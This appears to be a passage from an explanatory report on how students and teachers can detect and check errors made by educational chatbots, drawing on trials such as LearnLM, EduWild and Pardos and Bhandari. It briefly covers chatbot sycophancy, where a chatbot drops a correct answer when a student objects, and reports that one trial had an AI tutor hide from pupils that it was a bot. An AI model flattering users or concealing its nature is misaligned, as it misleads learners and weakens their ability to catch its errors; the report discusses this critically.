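Li and colleagues, whose earlier participants reported few of the errors planted in a statistics lesson, have also tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners in a science and maths setting adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers' summary does not give the size of these effects. They suggest that the chatbot's expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged once they stop using it.

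The mixed learning results make sense if constant doubt also puts students off correct explanations. A student who stops using the chatbot avoids its mistakes, but she also goes without help unless she turns to the textbook.

### Why the doubt has to vary

A warning on every answer can make a student more cautious, but it doesn't identify the wrong answers. In the invented example from earlier, Amira might become more like Chloe, who catches more errors but also rejects more right answers. Amira's d′ would rise only if the warning led her to check answers against something else.

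Suppose a student gets 200 answers in a year and four are wrong. One chatbot puts a notice under every answer. Another flags three of the four wrong answers, but also 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged answers | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on every answer | 200 | 4 (2%) | None left |
| Doubt that follows the risk | 23 | 3 (13%) | 1 of 177 (0.6%) |

With the first chatbot, a flagged answer is no more likely to be wrong than any other. With the second, the student can find three errors by checking 23 answers. If she picked 23 answers at random, she would most likely find none.

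Stated doubt is therefore useful only if it rises when an answer is more likely to be false. Even then, 20 of the 23 flagged answers are right, so a student who rejects them all without checking avoids three errors but also rejects 20 correct answers, which is under-reliance. The fourth error isn't flagged, which could make it more believable.

The model's own uncertainty is one possible source of such a signal. In a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, people generally overestimated how accurate LLMs were, but they judged accuracy better when the wording expressed uncertainty (UC Irvine, 2025). Blanchard and colleagues attribute the improvement to matching the wording to the model's internal confidence.

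A model can still be confidently wrong. GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option every time on two mechanics questions, so a display that measured confidence by repeating each question would have shown complete certainty in the wrong answers.

A chatbot can also signal doubt selectively by declining to answer some questions. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the SimpleQA questions and gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, but a student would still need help with the questions it declined.

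Warnings can also describe where a system tends to fail. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people given such descriptions were better at checking and at deciding when to rely on AI, across three kinds of task. In the Munich statistics exam, GPT-4 kept reading quartiles from the wrong table, so a note on that exercise could have prompted students to check which table the feedback used. Such warnings only work for faults that somebody has already found.

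### Confidence labels

Some designs show confidence as a label or a percentage. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several of these in June 2025 with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, medicine or school physics. The physics question asked for the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 N on a frictionless surface. The wrong answer was 8 m/s², from multiplying the two numbers instead of dividing the force by the mass to get 2 m/s².

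The researchers showed high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

| | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| Answers shown with high confidence | 3.77 |
| Answers shown with low confidence | 3.62 |

The confidence display affected ratings as much as the answer's correctness did, though both effects were small. There was no sign that it affected right and wrong answers differently, so a high-confidence label made a wrong answer slightly more believable. Real labels could do better if they matched the model's accuracy. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of decision-making, not of students, found that showing the AI's confidence reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

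People also disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, three of them under 18. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. A 23-year-old thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A student who thinks "85% confident" means the answer has been checked will check less than one who expects about three such answers in 20 to be wrong.

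The reason a chatbot gives for its uncertainty also has to make sense. One low-confidence version of the physics answer warned of possible "disagreement in the math world". There is no such disagreement about Newton's second law, and a student can't do much with the warning. A note that the chatbot might have multiplied where it should have divided would point her to the faulty step.

### Source links

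A student can learn more from a link than from a confidence score if she opens the link, but she may not. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, using versions from around July 2025. The researchers gave them no instructions about the sources. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's links, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5.

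The sample was tiny, and a student can notice a source's name without moving the mouse. But these students had been asked to evaluate accuracy, so people doing homework might click even less.

Links can also make an answer look better to people who never open them. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants saw only a screenshot, yet those shown source icons had a better first impression of the chatbot than those shown a confidence percentage. The icons appeared under both right and wrong answers.

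More encouragingly, Blanchard and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. They think this is because sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without helping anyone check it. If so, chatbots should make sources as quick to use as possible. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred to see the relevant passage in the chat. A student checking a claim about the 1833 Factory Act could then read the sentence about age limits without searching a whole page.

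### Shorter answers

Li and colleagues also tested a less wordy chatbot. Learners got better at detecting errors that contained logical fallacies, but they didn't use other resources more often.

These two results are consistent. A student can find a fallacy by reading the answer carefully, which is easier when the answer is short. Suppose a chatbot writes that students who sleep more get higher marks, so sleeping more must raise marks. The faulty step is easier to miss in the fourth of six paragraphs than in a one-sentence answer. But if the chatbot gives the wrong formula for a standard deviation, the student has to look up the formula to catch the error, and shorter answers didn't make learners do that.

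Shorter answers could also hide errors if the chatbot cuts the part that would reveal them. In the Estonian puzzles, the best clue to one wrong answer was a line of working in which an object weighed minus 200 grams. Giving only the final answer would have removed that clue. It seems better to cut repetition and background than the steps of a solution.

### Built-in prompts to check

A chatbot can also ask the student to do some of the checking. *EduGuard* (2026) describes a programming tutor that often asks students to trace a loop, predict what the code will output or explain why a condition failed. In a pilot with ten undergraduates, the over-reliance rate was 17% with this tutor and 38% with an ordinary one based on GPT-4o mini. The plausible ranges overlap (8% to 29% and 25% to 52%), and ten students are too few to show much.

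The researchers also worried about students copying correct code without thinking, so the lower rate may not mean that students caught more errors. Still, such a prompt gives a student something specific to do. In the earlier `range(5)` example, she would see that the chatbot's explanation was wrong if she wrote down each value of `i` as the program ran.

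## How can teachers check what chatbots tell students?

Teachers can test a chatbot before a lesson, approve or watch its messages during the lesson, and read a sample of the conversations afterwards. The best evidence comes from a UK trial in which human tutors read every message before a pupil saw it. Each tutor could handle only three or four conversations at once. Checking hints in advance takes much less time, at least in maths. These checks don't cover the general-purpose chatbots students use at home, unless students show the teacher their conversations.

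### Trying the chatbot before the lesson

Testing a chatbot with a few well-worded questions can make it look better than it is, because students leave out details and suggest wrong answers when they ask their own. A teacher gets a more realistic picture by asking each question in several ways and comparing the replies with an answer key. For a class learning about density, one question could be whether a solid block with a mass of 240 g and a volume of 80 cm³ floats in water.

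| What the teacher types | What a good reply does |
|---|---|
| The full question | Works out a density of 3 g/cm³ and explains that the block sinks |
| The full question, then "I got 0.33, so it floats, right?" | Points out that the student divided the volume by the mass |
| The question without the volume | Asks for the volume |

The version with the wrong suggestion tests for sycophancy, and the version with the missing volume tests whether the chatbot guesses. Each needs a new conversation, or the chatbot may use details from an earlier version.

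Trying each version several times also helps. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one time in ten still has a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row. But repetition can't replace the answer key, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as GPT-5.1 did on two mechanics questions.

Many educators seem to test their chatbots only briefly. *EduWild* also includes conversations with chatbots that educators in higher education built between February 2025 and July 2026. Half of the educators' conversations with their own chatbots lasted 1.3 minutes or less, though the educators often had several. The intended users, mostly adult students, typically chatted for 3.2 minutes, so they could run into mistakes that only appear later in a conversation.

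When teachers test a chatbot, it helps to argue with it. *ChatGPT as a tool for honing teachers' Socratic dialogue skills* (2024) describes an April 2023 exercise for 17 trainee physics and maths teachers in Sweden and Slovenia. The trainees reported 27 conversations with ChatGPT, and in 21 of them its first answer was wrong. They began comparing its answers with those students typically give, and saw that it handled factual questions better than conceptual ones. Wrong first answers are much rarer now, but teachers can still check whether a chatbot abandons a right answer when a student objects.

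### Restricting the chatbot to vetted material

Many school products let teachers upload a textbook chapter, notes or a mark scheme. In the university course assistant that Liu and colleagues studied, the software typically searched the course files for the two passages most similar to the student's question, then gave them to the LLM with the question. But the search can miss the passage the LLM needs.

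Of the 35 chatbots in *EduWild* that educators had released to their intended users, 32 had at least one reference file. Even so, 91 of the 900 conversations with those users (10%) contained incorrect content, though the rate per answer would be lower. GPT-4 also made mistakes in the Munich exam despite having the lecturers' solutions, and SmartTest, the law tutor, erred where its answer guide had a gap.

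Giving chatbots better instructions may reduce errors. *EduWild* randomly assigned 200 US college students to use one of ten chatbots, either in its original version or with extra instructions to, among other things, base its claims on the available evidence and check its reasoning. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the original versions and 2.1% of those with the new versions.

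That is a large improvement, but the researchers made several changes at once, so it's unclear how much this instruction contributed. The new versions also gave answers away too early in 9.8% of conversations, up from 6.0%. A teacher who adds such instructions should check that the chatbot still leaves students some work to do.

### Checking hints in advance

The safest restriction is to show students only text that someone has already checked. Many educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* used LLMs only to produce material they could review before it reached students.

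In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari asked ChatGPT-3.5 for worked solutions to 75 maths problems, to use as hints. Six undergraduates separately checked whether each hint had the right answer, correct working and appropriate language. On average, 24 of the 75 hints failed (32%), and each check took about 38 seconds. The checkers agreed almost perfectly.

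Every hint that failed had both a wrong answer and wrong working, so a teacher with an answer key could have caught them all by checking only the final answer. Teachers still need to read the working, though, because newer models can reach a right answer through a wrong step, as GPT-5 sometimes did on the Chinese exam questions.

The automatic check described earlier, which kept ChatGPT's most common answer, worked much better in algebra than in statistics, so a person would still have to check the statistics hints.

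Checking for errors doesn't guarantee that a hint teaches well. In the researchers' smaller pilot, *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023), 30% of ChatGPT's hints failed the check, and people learned more from human-written hints than from the ChatGPT hints that passed. The main experiment found no significant difference in learning between the two kinds of hint. Pardos and Bhandari think the pilot's result was misleading because many participants already had high scores before seeing any hints.

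Fixed hints also can't respond to a student who is still confused. For that, a teacher has to allow a conversation.

### Approving every message

In the LearnLM trial, the Eedi platform offered pupils either a prewritten hint or a live chat when they answered a maths question wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to hints and 74 to chats. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a tutor to approve, edit or replace. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

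*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged. They changed only one or two characters in another 2%, nearly always to delete or change an emoji. Tutors most often edited for pacing (44% of edits), usually because a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on while LearnLM kept asking questions. Another 34% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 20% changed its tone.

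The five factual errors the researchers found were easy to overlook. In one draft, the question to the pupil was whether the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another draft misstated the pupil's answer as "Certain" when it was "Impossible". Tutors corrected four of the five errors by changing fewer than ten characters. A hurried tutor could easily approve a draft with one wrong digit, and the count of five would not include that error.

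The table shows how pupils did after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| Help after a wrong answer | Got the same question right on the next try | Got the first question of the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Hint written in advance | 65% | 56% |
| Human tutor | 91% | 61% |
| LearnLM, with a tutor approving | 93% | 66% |

Pupils who had a live chat were much more likely to correct their mistake than those given fixed hints, so fixed hints have a disadvantage even when they are all accurate. The difference between LearnLM and human tutors on the next topic is less certain. It could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point in the human tutors' favour to 12 points in LearnLM's.

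The trial can't show how much the tutors' approval contributed, because no pupils received LearnLM's drafts unchecked. LearnLM made few known errors, so the tutors may have helped more by noticing when pupils were frustrated than by correcting facts. The researchers also warn that maths questions with precise answers suit this kind of system, so the trial provides little evidence about history or literature. The researchers work for Google and Eedi, so an independent trial would be useful.

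Approving every message also takes a lot of staff. After the trial, six tutors handled practice chats while six others played the pupils. A new chat started every minute until the tutor could no longer cope. On average, tutors reached their limit at 2.3 simultaneous chats when they wrote the messages themselves and 3.5 when LearnLM drafted them. Even with LearnLM's drafts, 15 pupils who wanted help at once would need about four tutors, so the method suits an online tutoring service better than a teacher alone with a class.

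### Watching a live view

With a live view, a teacher can see conversations as they happen but doesn't have to approve each message. No published trial seems to have measured how many errors teachers catch this way, but they probably catch only a small share. LearnLM drafted about eight messages per chat, and the practice chats lasted about five minutes. At that pace, ten pupils would together receive a message about every four seconds, which is too fast for a teacher to read, let alone check.

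A live view is more useful when the teacher knows which conversations to check. If the chatbot accepted the wrong density during testing, the teacher can open only the conversations about that question. The teacher can also see whether the chatbot is giving pupils full solutions, which are quicker to spot than a faulty step.

### Sampling the conversations afterwards

A teacher who can see the chat records can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of answers. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen answers are all right is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05. A teacher who checks 59 random answers and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is under 5%.

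Ruling out a lower error rate takes a larger sample. The times below assume 38 seconds per answer, as for the maths hints.

| Error rate to rule out | Answers to check, with no errors | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 18 minutes |
| 5% or more | 59 | 37 minutes |
| 2% or more | 149 | 1½ hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 3 hours |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the right number (3 ÷ 0.05 = 60).

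Good chatbots will often fail this strict test. One with a 2% error rate has only a 30% chance of giving 59 answers without an error. If the teacher finds one error in 59 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. A teacher who wants to allow for one error and still rule out a rate of 5% needs to plan on checking 93 answers from the start.

The sample has to be random, because the first 59 answers may all come from the easiest exercise, and the answers that pupils complained about will make the chatbot look worse than it is. A teacher can number the chatbot's answers and use a spreadsheet to pick some at random. They also need to read enough of each conversation to know what the pupil was asking.

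The calculation also assumes that the teacher notices every error. If the teacher misses half of them, finding no errors in 59 answers means only that the error rate is probably under 10%.

A random sample can also miss an error that recurs in one exercise. In the Munich exam, Herklotz and colleagues found 34 pieces of feedback in which GPT-4 read quartiles from the wrong table. A lecturer who checked 59 of the 2,389 pieces at random would almost certainly have found some error, but would have had a 43% chance of missing all 34 of these. So it is worth reading a few answers from every exercise, then more from any exercise where one is wrong.

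A teacher can find errors quickly by first checking the chatbot's feedback on pupils' wrong answers. At the Munich error rates, 59 pieces of feedback on wrong answers would contain six or seven errors on average, compared with one or two in 59 pieces on right answers. But checking only feedback on wrong answers would overstate the chatbot's overall error rate.

Even a good random sample covers only the questions those pupils asked at that time. A chatbot that did well on fractions may do badly on graphs, and next year's class may word its questions differently. The supplier can also replace the underlying model. Teachers should therefore test the chatbot again after an update or when they start a new topic.

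### What to look for, and what to do about an error

A chatbot can give true information that doesn't address the student's mistake. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues analysed 249 student-chatbot exchanges from a US undergraduate C++ course in spring 2024. Two experts judged whether the chatbot had identified and located the student's mistake, whether it had given guidance, and whether that guidance and the suggested next steps were correct.

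The chatbot did worst at diagnosing mistakes and best at giving accurate guidance and correct next steps. A teacher who only checks whether each sentence is true could therefore miss the most common weakness. For example, if a pupil calculates density by dividing volume by mass, a reply that correctly defines density is of little use unless it addresses her mistake.

An LLM can help teachers check long chat records. *EduWild* used one to label most of its 900 conversations for 29 kinds of failure. On 45 conversations that two researchers had also labelled, the LLM's agreement with the researchers' final labels was 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if about a tenth of those 45 contained incorrect content, the LLM's ability to recognise it was tested on only four or five. A teacher could use an LLM to pick out suspicious answers, but would still need to read a random sample of the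 rest to look for errors it missed.

When a teacher finds an error, it makes sense to correct it with the whole class, because other pupils may have received the same answer. Such feedback may have helped the London econometrics students who missed ChatGPT's error, though that study had no comparison group. The teacher can also show the class the wrong answer, without naming the pupil, and ask them to find the fault, as in an erroneous worked example.

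### Do teachers notice the errors?

Every check described here depends on the teacher recognising a wrong answer. No one seems to have published an experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-written lesson materials and counted how many of the errors teachers caught, in or outside their own subject. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and small studies.

Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. A computer science teacher among them had used AI to write a 12-question test and found that only three or four of the questions matched the textbook. The others weren't necessarily wrong, but his students' exams would follow the textbook. He still uses AI to write tests and checks each one against the textbook.

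Teachers have more trouble checking AI's answers on topics they don't know well. A science teacher in the same study tried twice to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help and failed both times. The lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook, and the teacher now reads the textbook before using AI. A physics teacher warned that AI can make incorrect content look polished, so a teacher who doesn't know the subject would pass it on to students.

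Farooq and colleagues found that teachers tended to give work to AI when they could check the output against something outside the model, such as a textbook or mark scheme. Checking against such sources is also a sensible way to catch hallucinations. But the study relied on what teachers said and didn't test whether they caught errors.

Experienced teachers can improve AI-written material even when it contains no obvious errors. In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), maths teachers reviewed problems that an AI system had adapted for their students. They found no mathematical errors in the final versions. However, they asked 25 times for clearer maths or different vocabulary and objected 16 times to the choice of numbers, and one teacher noticed that a problem about circles no longer included any.

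Students still left 18 comments about unclear maths, and one student couldn't tell whether something was positive or negative. A teacher who knows what a problem is supposed to mean may not notice that it is ambiguous, so having a student or colleague try it first could help.

Seeing a hallucination doesn't necessarily make teachers more cautious. Ten of the educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* had noticed one, but they weren't consistently more worried about hallucinations than those who hadn't. The educators who hadn't noticed any may not have encountered any, or may have missed them.

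A checklist might help teachers review chatbot answers more thoroughly. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), trainee teachers judged ChatGPT-3.5's answers on clarity, correctness, appropriateness and precision. Judging clarity and correctness separately could keep teachers from assuming that a clear answer is correct. But the study examined how the trainees' opinions of ChatGPT changed, so it doesn't show whether the criteria helped them find errors.

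### What official guidance asks for

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards for England. They are mainly for developers and suppliers, though schools can use them when choosing a product. Several of the standards could reduce the harm from chatbot errors:

- Products should avoid sycophancy, flattery and unjustified confidence.
- Products should record what users type and how the chatbot replies.
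- Suppliers should test new versions or models for safety before releasing them.
- Suppliers should support claims about their products with strong evidence.
- Products for learners should start with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt.

Teachers can check a sample of the records if they have access to them. The rule about hints deals more with copying than with errors, and copying may have done more harm in the Turkish trial.

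A product could meet all these standards and still make many mistakes in chemistry, because the standards set no maximum rate of factual errors and don't require suppliers to publish their products' error rates. Products must alert staff when a pupil tries to access harmful content and report how often pupils ask the AI to do their thinking for them, but they don't have to warn anyone that a chatbot has given a class the wrong formula.

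A single limit on error rates would be hard to set because they vary so much by subject and type of question. Suppliers could still publish their error rates for each subject and age group, and how they measured them. Until they do, a school can ask for those figures, and ask whether teachers can download the chat records and whether the supplier will tell them when the model changes.

The standards would also rule out part of the set-up in the LearnLM trial, which took place before their current version came out. The researchers told LearnLM to act as a tutor called Claire and to hide from pupils that it was a bot. Pupils knew that their tutors might use AI, but not in which chats. The Department for Education now expects products not to mislead users, and to avoid names that make them seem like people. A pupil who thinks a person wrote every message has no reason to watch for a chatbot's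 errors.

It isn't yet clear how suppliers will apply these standards. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asks for imagined classroom examples, which the university and the department will use to show what the standards mean in practice. Examples of factual errors would be especially helpful, because terms like "unjustified confidence" are hard to apply without them.

The guidance for school staff is more general. The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education* (2025) includes a training module, updated in May 2026, that it recommends for all school and college staff. The module groups the main risks under safeguarding, ethics, data and intellectual property, with no separate heading for factual errors. In April 2026, the minister Olivia Bailey called for careful assessment of any AI use by pupils, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*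 (2026). Her answer does not explain how schools should check for errors.

### Does checking take more time than AI saves?

Checking everything a chatbot produces may take a teacher as much work as doing the task without AI, depending on what the teacher is checking.

Checking a chatbot's maths hints can take much less time than writing hints by hand. Pardos and Bhandari's checks took 47 minutes in total and left about 51 usable hints, or less than a minute per usable hint. They cite earlier estimates that writing the hints for one problem by hand, and entering the problem into a simple tutoring system, takes 11 to 25 minutes. Their model failed a third of the time, and teachers using a current model would waste far fewer checks.

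The objection is much stronger for live conversations. In the practice chats, tutors who approved LearnLM's messages could handle an estimated 41 sessions an hour, compared with 35 when they wrote the messages themselves. The estimated cost per session fell from about £1.00 to £0.86. LearnLM accounted for less than half a penny of that and nearly all the rest was the tutor's time, so checking used up most of what an unsupervised chatbot would have saved.

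Checking is also slow when there is no answer key. If a history worksheet contains ten factual claims and each takes five minutes to look up, checking it takes 50 minutes. Adapting a page from a good textbook would probably be quicker. A teacher who knows the period well can skip many of these searches, which is another reason to use AI mainly for familiar topics.

Some teachers have much less time to check than others. A government-school maths teacher in Punjab had classes of 50 to 70 pupils and had missed a month of lessons because of other duties, including polio campaigns and elections. The teacher expected colleagues with such a backlog to stop thinking about whether AI's effects were good or bad. Farooq and colleagues found that four of the five private-school teachers they interviewed had strong institutional support, but none of the six government-school teachers did. Schools that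 encourage teachers to use AI should therefore set aside time for checking.

Sharing the work makes it more manageable. In a class of 30, checking 59 maths answers takes little more than a minute per pupil, and a department that uses the same chatbot and exercises can divide the sample between its teachers. One teacher can also check a set of hints that every class then uses, whereas an approved chat message helps only one pupil.

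A school that measures only the time AI saves its teachers could miss harm to students. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial in which some teachers got an AI teaching assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and those whose teachers had already been weaker also scored lower on final exams. It's unclear whether unnoticed errors contributed to these effects.
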